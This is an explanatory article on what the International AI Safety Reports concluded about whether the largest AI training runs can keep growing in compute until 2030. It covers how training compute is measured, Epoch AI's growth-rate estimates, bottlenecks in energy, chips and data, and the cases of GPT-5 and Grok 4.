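# What the International AI Safety Reports concluded about scaling AI training compute to 2030

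## The reports and how training compute is measured

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced systems. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. Its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) houses the secretariat, according to the British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Every edition considers whether developers can keep increasing the computing power used in their largest training runs at the recent pace until 2030.

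The series has three editions. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the Interim report, came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts, in time for a summit in Seoul. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the 2025 report, followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the 2026 report in February 2026, with more than 100 experts, ahead of a summit in India. Two shorter Key Updates came out in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and their implications for risk, the second on technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained the need for these updates in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The series is separate from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. That panel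 released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2025 report, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the panel's members. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is missing from the later list; a Commerce Department official represented it on the 2025 panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writing team under Bengio has full discretion over the text. Industry reviewers of the 2026 report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

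The reports synthesise existing research and make no policy recommendations. They add no measurements of their own, so their statements about compute can be no more reliable than the studies they draw on. Their conclusions do not commit the governments on the panel, whose nominees gave only technical feedback on the 2026 report.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One multiplication or addition of numbers in the usual computer format for fractions is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations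 per second, measures a chip's speed.

The total is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100%, mainly because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Running 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, for 30 days at 40% utilisation provides roughly 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times as much. Matching it would take 5,000 of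 these chips four months at the same utilisation.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a yardstick for whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider has further duties. The 30-day run in the example uses ten times the first amount and a tenth of the second.

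In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call this way of counting the hardware-based approach. They set beside it a parameter-based approach, which starts from the model instead of the machines. For a standard language model the usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is the unit of text that a model reads, often a word or part of one. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, the same as the 30-day run. Seeing whether the two methods agree helps to check a company's declared figure.

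Companies often don't declare a figure, so outsiders have to infer the inputs from whatever a company has revealed about its chips, its schedule or the size of its model. The Interim report reproduces a chart of such estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which expects most of them to be accurate to within a factor of two. For recent models whose makers disclose little, such as GPT-4, the margin widens to a factor of five. That is a wide margin for a single model, but it is small compared with the ten-billion-fold growth that the chart covers.

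The total also depends on which computation is counted. Developers first train a model on large datasets (pre-training), then refine it in later stages (post-training), and they increasingly use one model to generate training material for another. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to updating the weights of the deployed model, with specific exclusions. They concede that newer methods make some computation harder to classify. In self-play, for example, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of its training computation looks like ordinary use.

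### Other quantities called compute

Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer requests. A training run happens once, but every request requires inference, so a popular model can easily use more compute answering requests than it did in training. The Interim report cites an estimate that inference already produced 60% of the emissions from Google's AI infrastructure in 2022. Inference compute has since also become a way to improve performance. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they can write more steps.

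A company's total compute is larger still, because it includes inference, the training runs that produce released models, and all the experiments along the way. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 report that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. A company can therefore double its stock of chips without enlarging its biggest training run, or enlarge that run for a while by taking chips from other work. Announcements of new data centres are evidence about total capacity, so using them to forecast training runs also requires an assumption about how companies will divide that capacity.

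Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given performance, rather than how much hardware is used. If a new method is three times as efficient as the old one, a run of 10^24 FLOP matches what used to take 3 × 10^24. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A chart of training compute alone would make GPT-5 look like a step backwards. Gains in efficiency multiply gains in compute, so a year in which compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold has the effect of twelve times the compute under the old method. Forecasts sometimes quote this combined figure and sometimes only the growth in compute, so readers have to check which.

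### Scaling laws

Researchers forecast training compute because language models have been found to improve predictably as it grows. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its "loss" is higher when it gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. The best-known form comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, from which the 2025 report takes a chart. It is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. With exponents of around a third, each doubling of the parameters shrinks the second term by about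 a fifth, and doubling the data does much the same to the third. Loss therefore keeps falling with scale, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute. A developer can fit such a curve to small runs and estimate how well a far larger model will predict text before training it. Work on scaling laws guided the development of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, according to the Interim report.

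The curves are regularities that researchers have observed. In the 2025 report, Bengio describes them as having held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute, with no mathematical guarantee beyond the range of the data and no established breakdown. Lower loss is also not the same as useful skill. Average scores on broad tests rise fairly smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. For example, language models of a certain size became able to add large numbers accurately once users prompted them to work step by step. A few abilities have worsened for a time as models grew. When asked to finish a well-known phrase with a new ending, larger models were more likely to reproduce the ending they had memorised. A forecast of compute therefore supports a fairly confident forecast of loss, at least near the range already tested, but a much less certain forecast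 of what a model will be able to do. Forecasting compute is still worthwhile because compute, unlike conceptual breakthroughs, depends on things that analysts can count, such as chips, electricity and money.

### Compound growth and the base year

The editions express growth in training compute as a yearly multiple, about 4x in the first two and about 5x in the third. Growth of 4x a year means doubling every six months.

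| Years of growth | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 78,125 |

Over five years, growth of 5x a year makes the largest run about three times as large as growth of 4x a year would. The number of years matters even more, and it depends on where the count starts. The 2026 report gives 125-fold growth by 2030 in a summary and roughly 3,000 times today's compute in the body of the same chapter. At 5x a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five.

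Multiples from different editions also need to be converted into FLOP before they can be compared, because they start from different models. In the 2025 report, Bengio projects that training runs by 2030 could use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That comes to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The multiple in the 2026 report is 3,000, but it starts from later and larger models. Bengio and colleagues write there that the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and 3,000 times that is 3 × 10^29, so the smaller multiple implies a larger training run.

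### Feasibility, payment and capability

People who ask whether scaling can continue may mean one of three things: whether it is technically feasible, meaning that the physical supply of chips, power and data does not rule it out; whether anyone will pay for it; or whether larger runs will make models more capable. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. There could be enough chips and electricity for a run that no investor wants to finance, and a company could finance a run that lowers the model's loss as predicted but disappoints customers.

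Models can also become more capable while training runs stay about the same size. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. They report that this and similar gains came largely without larger training runs. The gains came mostly from training models to reason and letting them use more compute when they answer.

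The reports mostly treat the three questions separately. The Interim report has one section on whether resources will grow rapidly and another on whether that growth would bring rapid advances. In the 2025 report, Bengio calls scaling at current rates technically feasible until about 2030, and says its effect on capabilities and its economic return are both unclear. But the summary of the same chapter calls the expected scaling "likely feasible, depending on investment and policy decisions", which makes willingness to pay part of feasibility. Each question needs different evidence. Chip production, grid capacity and stocks of text help show whether scaling is feasible, and company accounts and spending plans help show whether companies will pay for it. Finding out whether the resulting models are better requires testing them.

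## What each edition concluded about scaling to 2030

Between 2024 and 2026, the reports became more definite about physical supply. The Interim report left open whether training compute could keep growing at its recent pace. The 2025 report concluded that it probably could until 2030, and the 2026 report repeated this with fewer conditions. Over the same period, the reports became less definite about the years after 2030 and came to treat investment as the main unknown.

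### The Interim report: a projection to 2026

The Interim report's projection for training compute, in Section 2.4, extends only to the end of 2026. The report says that if recent trends continue, developers will by then train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published when it was written, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. In the executive summary, the baseline for the same increase is the largest models of 2023.

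These ranges follow from the yearly growth rates in section 2.3, which are 4x for compute and 1.5x to 3x for algorithmic efficiency. At 4x a year, compute grows 40-fold in two years and eight months and 100-fold in three years and four months. Since the growth rate for compute is fixed, its range seems to reflect uncertainty about the starting date. The range for efficiency reflects uncertainty about the growth rate. Over two years and eight months, efficiency grows about 3-fold at 1.5x a year and about 19-fold at 3x a year.

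Both projections depend on the trend lasting, and Bengio reported that experts were still debating whether rapid scaling could continue and for how long. Section 2.4.2 describes the possible obstacles cautiously, stating that data bottlenecks "may limit rapid scaling", energy demands "could strain" the grid, and problems in chip production "may limit" compute. Bengio also described ways around each obstacle, such as training on the same text several times or buying a large share of the world's chips. He did not weigh the obstacles against the remedies or reach a conclusion about 2030, though he noted that some researchers believed a shortage of good online text could slow scaling by then. He also warned that there was too little evidence to show whether the pace of growth had changed within the 2020s.

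### The 2025 report: "likely feasible"

Eight months later, section 1.3 of the 2025 report extended the projection to 2030. If trends continued, the largest training runs would use roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. The report no longer gave the lower figure of 40x. New research suggested that scaling this much was "likely feasible, depending on investment and policy decisions".

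Bengio then warned that it was "more likely that today's pace of scaling will become infeasible after the 2020s", because of bottlenecks in data, chip production, capital and local energy supply. He did not say what this was more likely than. He may have meant only that the pace was more likely to become infeasible after 2030 than before it, or that it would probably become infeasible. Either way, he expected the favourable conditions to be temporary.

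The 2025 report states its conclusion more strongly in some parts than in others. In the key findings, Bengio wrote that rapid scaling "may remain physically feasible for at least several years". In section 1.3, he called it technically feasible until at least about 2030. In the executive summary, he gave the 10,000x projection and listed possible bottlenecks, but he left out the main change since the Interim report, the judgment that the projection was likely to be feasible.

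Section 1.3 also contains a separate judgement on each input:

- **Power:** energy bottlenecks would likely not prevent scaling at current rates until the end of the decade, depending on investment and policy.
- **Chips:** the constraints were significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continued.
- **Data:** there was likely enough for pre-training until 2030, with highly uncertain projections after that. Bengio also wrote that demand could exhaust human-written internet text by 2030, so this verdict relies on images, video and machine-generated data to make up the difference.
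- **Communication between chips:** the difficulty of moving data among very many chips might prevent extremely large runs. Some estimates put the limit as low as 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and others as high as 10 million times.

The lowest of those communication limits is the same size as the run that Bengio projected for 2030, so on the most pessimistic estimate the trend would reach it at the end of the decade. The estimates as a whole have "many orders of magnitude of uncertainty", according to the caption to his chart of physical constraints. "Likely feasible" therefore describes where most of the estimates fall, with very wide margins around them.

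### The First Key Update: larger runs, but gains from elsewhere

By October 2025, better models depended less directly on larger training runs. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that many of the biggest gains of the past year had come from post-training, where one of the most important techniques was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 fields, models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly, and the best models in August 2025 answered about 26% correctly.

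Bengio and colleagues noted that the four models with the largest training runs to date had all come out in 2025. This is good evidence that the largest training runs were still growing, but weak evidence of how fast, since growth of either 2x or 5x a year would produce new records. The update contains no new projection for 2030.

Its findings matter more for whether companies will pay for scaling than for whether scaling is feasible. A company that can improve a model cheaply after pre-training has less reason to pay for a much larger pre-training run. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, so a shift towards post-training does not necessarily reduce a company's total training compute.

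### The 2026 report: feasible if investors keep paying

In section 1.3 of the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the largest training runs could become 125 times as large by 2030 before supplies of energy, chips or data imposed "hard limits". A technical supplement to the section repeats the 2025 report's figure of 10,000x. Bengio and colleagues call exponential growth in compute, algorithmic techniques and data "technically feasible until around 2030", and add that compute per model could keep growing at current rates without meeting "fundamental bottlenecks" in chip manufacturing or energy production. Because these conclusions concern only "hard" limits and "fundamental" bottlenecks, a shortage that delayed a training run by a year, or doubled its cost, would be consistent with them.

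Bengio and colleagues give more detailed judgements in the supplement at the end of the section. They write that energy will likely not prevent compute from scaling before the end of the decade, and that chip production is unlikely to do so "if investment is sustained", the same condition as in the 2025 report. They add, unlike in the 2025 report, that nobody knows whether similar levels of investment will continue, and call this "a major reason" why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. In the main text, they write that companies might cut spending sharply if they failed to earn revenue from their data centres. Growth of 5x a year would then slow substantially, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

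The 2026 report's warning about the years after 2030 is much softer than the 2025 report's. In the 2025 report, Bengio himself judged that the pace was more likely to become infeasible. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues attribute a milder view to "some experts", who expect data, chips, capital and energy to become harder to obtain at the necessary scale. They add that researchers may find more efficient methods or new approaches that avoid the bottlenecks, and they call it "highly uncertain" which of these considerations will matter most. They back away from the earlier forecast without citing new evidence that the bottlenecks after 2030 have eased.

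The 2026 verdict leaves out other parts of the earlier one. The detailed discussion no longer includes the judgement that there is likely enough pre-training data until 2030, although data still appears in the opening statement about hard limits. The supplement instead describes how developers could make up for scarce text with other kinds of data. It does not cover the limits on communication between chips, which on the 2025 report's lowest estimate would start to constrain training runs at about the projected size. The condition about policy decisions is also missing. Some of these omissions make the 2026 verdict sound firmer than the earlier one, but none amounts to a new finding.

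In the same section, under "Evidence gaps", Bengio and colleagues acknowledge limited evidence on whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace with demand, so "technically feasible" is their best estimate from a small body of research.

This seems to remain the latest judgement on scaling in the series, and no later Key Update appears to have revised it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), from November 2025, dealt with safeguards and risk management. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, describes the update as the second of two.

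### The growth rates in each edition

The projections start from estimates of how fast each input has grown in recent years. The table shows each edition's yearly rates.

| Growth per year | Interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 4x (pre-training) | about 5x |
| Training dataset size | 2.5x | 2.5x (pre-training) | 2.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x | 3x, with "higher uncertainty" | 2x to 6x |
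| Energy for chips during training | 3x | 3x | no rate given |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x | 1.3x | no rate given |

The 4x and 5x rates for compute may describe different groups of models, so the rise does not necessarily mean that growth sped up. The Interim report supported the 4x rate with the average for notable machine learning models since 2010. The 5x rate in the 2026 report applies only to the most compute-intensive models.

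The central estimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency stayed at about 3x a year between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but the 2026 edition also gives a range of 2x to 6x to show the uncertainty. In a passage on challenges for policymakers, Bengio and colleagues explain that past data still suggest about 3x a year but cannot rule out other rates in that range.

The International AI Safety Report also states that progress at the upper bound, 6x a year, could let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That figure is too low, because four years at that rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. A reduction of 10 to 100 times over four years corresponds to yearly rates of about 1.8x to 3.2x, near the bottom of the range.

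The two missing rates would have been useful, because the earlier figures can be checked against one another. Growth in compute equals growth in energy use multiplied by growth in chips' operations per unit of energy. The Interim report estimated that chips' energy efficiency improves by roughly 30% a year. Multiplying that 1.3x improvement by 3x growth in energy use gives 3.9x, which agrees with compute growth of 4x. If chips are still improving at that rate, compute growth of 5x a year requires energy use to grow by about 3.8x a year. The 2026 report does not give this rate, but it forecasts that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, up from 1 to 5 gigawatts in the 2025 report.

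### Energy in the executive summary and in the supplement

The executive summary of the 2026 report presents energy as a more serious constraint than the supplement does. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues write that progress could plausibly slow or plateau before 2030, for example because of "bottlenecks in data or energy". In the supplement, they write that energy bottlenecks "will likely not prevent compute scaling" this decade. Someone who read only the summary would therefore look for the first sign of a slowdown in the electricity supply, although the supplement gives more reason to watch investors.

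The two statements are compatible, since an event with a one-in-five chance is both plausible and unlikely. The summary is also about progress in capabilities, while the supplement is about compute. This difference helps reconcile the statements more on data than on energy. Poor data could hold back a model however many chips its developer owned, but electricity affects capabilities only through compute. An energy shortage could still slow progress without stopping the largest training run, because experiments and inference also need power and a company might give the largest run priority.

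The supplement's figures also allow for a possible power shortage. Bengio and colleagues judge that American efforts to build and connect power supplies are likely to be enough for training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts, but a run at the top of their range for 2030 would need 60% more than that. In the 2025 report, the whole range was below 10 gigawatts. The expected requirement has more than tripled since then while the conclusion has stayed the same, which leaves a smaller margin for error.

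Energy, then, is best read as a possible cause of a slowdown that the writers consider improbable before 2030. If so, the summary's examples are poorly chosen, because they leave out investment, the uncertainty that the supplement singles out.

### The four OECD scenarios

The 2026 report also sets out four scenarios for AI in 2030, taken from the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not represent the OECD's official views. The scenarios differ mainly in what AI systems can do by 2030, but each also rests on assumptions about the inputs to training.

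In the first scenario, progress stalls. Bengio and colleagues list several possible causes, any one of which could be enough: diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing resources or "other critical inputs", a significant drop in investment, or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. The list includes data and energy only implicitly, under "other critical inputs".

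In the second scenario, progress slows. Developers keep scaling, but investors see lower returns, and bottlenecks in hardware, infrastructure, natural resources, data supply and energy limit how fast compute and data can grow. This is the only one of the four scenarios that mentions energy.

The third scenario, in which progress continues, is the closest to the report's conclusion about feasibility. In this scenario, compute and data keep growing and meet no substantial limits before 2030. Bengio and colleagues do not mention investment here, although the larger runs would need funding.

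In the fourth scenario, progress accelerates. Scaling of pre-training, post-training and inference continues or speeds up, and algorithmic breakthroughs and AI coding assistants add to its effect. The description does not mention data, energy or investment, although faster scaling would probably need more of all three.

Training compute follows its trend in the third and fourth scenarios, but it could also do so in the first, if companies kept building larger models that turned out to be hardly any better. The scenarios therefore cannot be turned into odds on compute growth.

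Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios for AI progress plausible but give no probabilities, so assigning each a 25% chance would be arbitrary. The UK government's separate *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* has five scenarios for the same period, and equal shares there would be 20% each only because it divides the possibilities differently. It says of its scenarios, "They are not predictions." A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go, and governments can use it to test whether a plan would still work in those conditions.

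Bengio and colleagues don't estimate the probability that training compute will keep growing at 5x a year until 2030. The 2026 report does include probability estimates for a different question, in its discussion of automated AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", who are skilled at forecasting in general, gave 8%.

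## Records of past training runs and the growth rate they show

The rates of 4x and 5x a year come from records of individual training runs, which Epoch AI collects in a public database. In November 2026 the database listed 3,731 models, 1,429 of them with a training compute figure. Epoch AI's staff find new models through academic papers, press releases and a weekly automated search. Epoch AI flags a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than a million dollars to develop. Most published growth rates describe these notable models or the largest ones.

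### Estimating the size of one run

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, multiplied by the number of passes through the data. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the count includes only the parameters in use.

If a developer has described its chips but not its model, Epoch AI multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation. For example, OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. A V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format that Epoch AI assumes, so at an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The guess about utilisation adds little error, because large runs typically achieve between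 30% and 50%.

Both methods work for Meta's Llama 2 70B, one of the best-documented language models. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported that training took 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two results differ by 9%.

The leading companies now seldom disclose enough for either method. When they don't, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that matches the score of the model in question. This works only if that model's developer gets about as much performance out of each operation as the others did. A company with better methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI tries to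 limit this error by comparing models of similar algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI now states wider margins than the factors of two and five in the Interim report. Its 90% intervals are a factor of 3 around "Confident" records, 10 around "Likely" ones and about 30 around "Speculative" ones. It classes GPT-4, the base for the 10,000x projection, as "Speculative" because it inferred the model's chips and training time from secondhand press reports. A factor of 30 in either direction from the central estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is hard to believe, because it would mean GPT-4 was trained with less compute than Llama 2.

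### From single runs to a growth rate

In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date. A straight line on this scale means that compute grows by a constant multiple each year. A slope of 0.6 powers of ten per year means growth of about 4x, and a slope of 0.7 means about 5x.

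To test how much the slope depended on which models were in the database, they drew 1,000 random samples from it, allowing repeats, and refitted the line to each. The interval covers the middle 90% of the results. Errors in the estimates for individual models largely cancel out in such a fit, but an error that affects most of the newest models in the same direction does not. Over six years, growth of 5x a year leads to runs 3.8 times as large as growth of 4x. If Epoch AI had misjudged the compute of the newest models by that factor, which is well within its margin for a "Likely" record, it could mistake one rate for the other.

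| Models | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest at release | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models at release | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

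Sevilla and Roldán count a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest up to its release date. The choice of ten makes little difference, since any cut-off from 5 to 20 gives growth of between 5.1x and 5.5x a year from 2010. The choice of period matters much more, because a line that bends in about 2018 fitted the frontier models better than a straight one in all 1,000 samples, and growth after the bend was about 4x a year. Sevilla and Roldán suggest, without much confidence, that growth may have slowed because early experiments used much less compute than existing chips could provide, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs of about 10^22 FLOP began to require large dedicated clusters.

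The result also depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind, are counted. Both used most of their compute to simulate games for their own training, and Sevilla and Roldán left them out as untypical of modern machine learning. Including them lowers the estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2024, but it would be harder to defend now that companies train language models by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts at problems.

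Training compute grew fastest for language models, at more than 9x a year, because they started small. They caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020, with GPT-3, and compute for the largest language models has since grown at about 5x a year. The 2026 report's 5x matches the rate for these largest language models, which explains most of its difference from the 4x in the earlier editions. Epoch AI still gave 5x for them in September 2026, with an interval of 4x to 6x. Its rate for notable models had risen slightly to 4.4x by September 2025, according to its *Data on AI Models*.

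These rates describe a group of large models, but the reports' projections concern only the largest run, so the relevant comparison is between record holders. GPT-3 held the record in May 2020 with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. That increase over just over five years works out to growth of about 4.3x a year, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

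To check their growth rates, Sevilla and Roldán projected forward from GPT-3 and compared the results with later record-holders. Growth of 4x a year gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, and 5x gives 8 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that month, took an estimated 5 × 10^25. This match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the data behind the two rates included Gemini Ultra. Using only models from before GPT-3, they found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier ones. Those rates give a range of about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the same month. Gemini Ultra falls inside that range, but the ends are about 15 times apart after only three and a half years, and a forecast made in 2026 for 2030 has to look further ahead.

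Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) calculates a slightly lower rate, 3.5x a year, by multiplying growth in spending (about 2.6x a year) by growth in the compute each dollar buys (about 1.35x a year).

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to each of these factors for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and chip speed 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

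The three rates multiply to 3.65x, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. The gap arises because developers disclose different details for different models, so Epoch AI estimated each rate from a different set of models. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

Of the three, training time is the least likely to keep growing. A developer that starts a very long run is committed to the chips and methods available at the start, while a rival that starts later can use better ones and finish at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. Training time for the largest language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach nine months around 2027, with an estimated range of 2025 to 2029.

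If training time then stopped growing and the other two rates held, compute would grow by about 2.4x a year. Over three years it would grow 14-fold, compared with 49-fold if runs kept getting longer. To maintain 5x a year, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run by about 3.5x a year, twice the past rate. A simple extrapolation of total compute doesn't show that they would need this many more chips, and whether chipmakers can supply them is a separate question.

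Runs may be further from the limit than this trend suggests. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. If so, runs could more than double in length before reaching the limit. The estimates could also mean that developers have already stopped lengthening runs, which would make sense if methods are improving quickly and each extra month of training delays the use of newer ones.

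### The reports' multiples in FLOP

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues give three multiples for the compute used in the largest training runs of 2030: 10,000 times GPT-4, roughly 3,000 times "today", and 125-fold growth with no stated base. They do not explain how they got the 125-fold figure. At 5x a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five, so the 125-fold figure would fit a start in 2027, but nothing in the chapter confirms this.

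The FLOP figures in the table below do not appear in the 2026 report. Each is a multiple times the training compute of a base model. Where the report names no model, the base is Grok 4, the largest known training run when the report came out. The last column shows the growth needed to get from Grok 4's training compute in mid-2025 to the projected compute in mid-2030.

| Multiple | Base | Largest run in 2030 | Growth needed from Grok 4 |
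|---|---|---|---|
| 125x | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.6x a year |
| 10,000x | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 3.3x a year |
| 3,000x | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 5.0x a year |

The largest result is 24 times the smallest. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the report's minimum for the biggest runs, 3,000x growth gives 3 × 10^29 FLOP, fairly close to the 10,000x projection. But Grok 4 used about five times that minimum. If "today" means the largest run then known, the 3,000x projection rises to 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, just under the 2 × 10^30 that Bengio and colleagues think chip production would allow.

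So the three multiples are different forecasts. The 10,000x projection would still be met if growth slowed to 3.3x a year from Grok 4 onwards, while the 3,000x projection requires growth not to slow at all. The 125x projection would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP only if it started from a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the training compute of Grok 4.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Grok 4 used about 25 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, almost exactly the record that growth of 4x a year would have produced by July 2025. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier model in the main GPT series had probably used more compute than the one before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

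The reason is that the methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using the new methods could cut pre-training to a tenth and still reach the same performance, so a run with 100 units of pre-training and one of post-training could shrink to ten and one.

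OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time. Post-training on that scale requires specially prepared data and many experiments, which take longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, rivals such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the best-performing models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5x a year over that period would have made the largest runs 56 times the size of GPT-4's. Some companies trained larger models, but these were not always better. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals' best models. A trend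 fitted to the largest runs therefore overstates how fast compute grew in the models that people considered the best.

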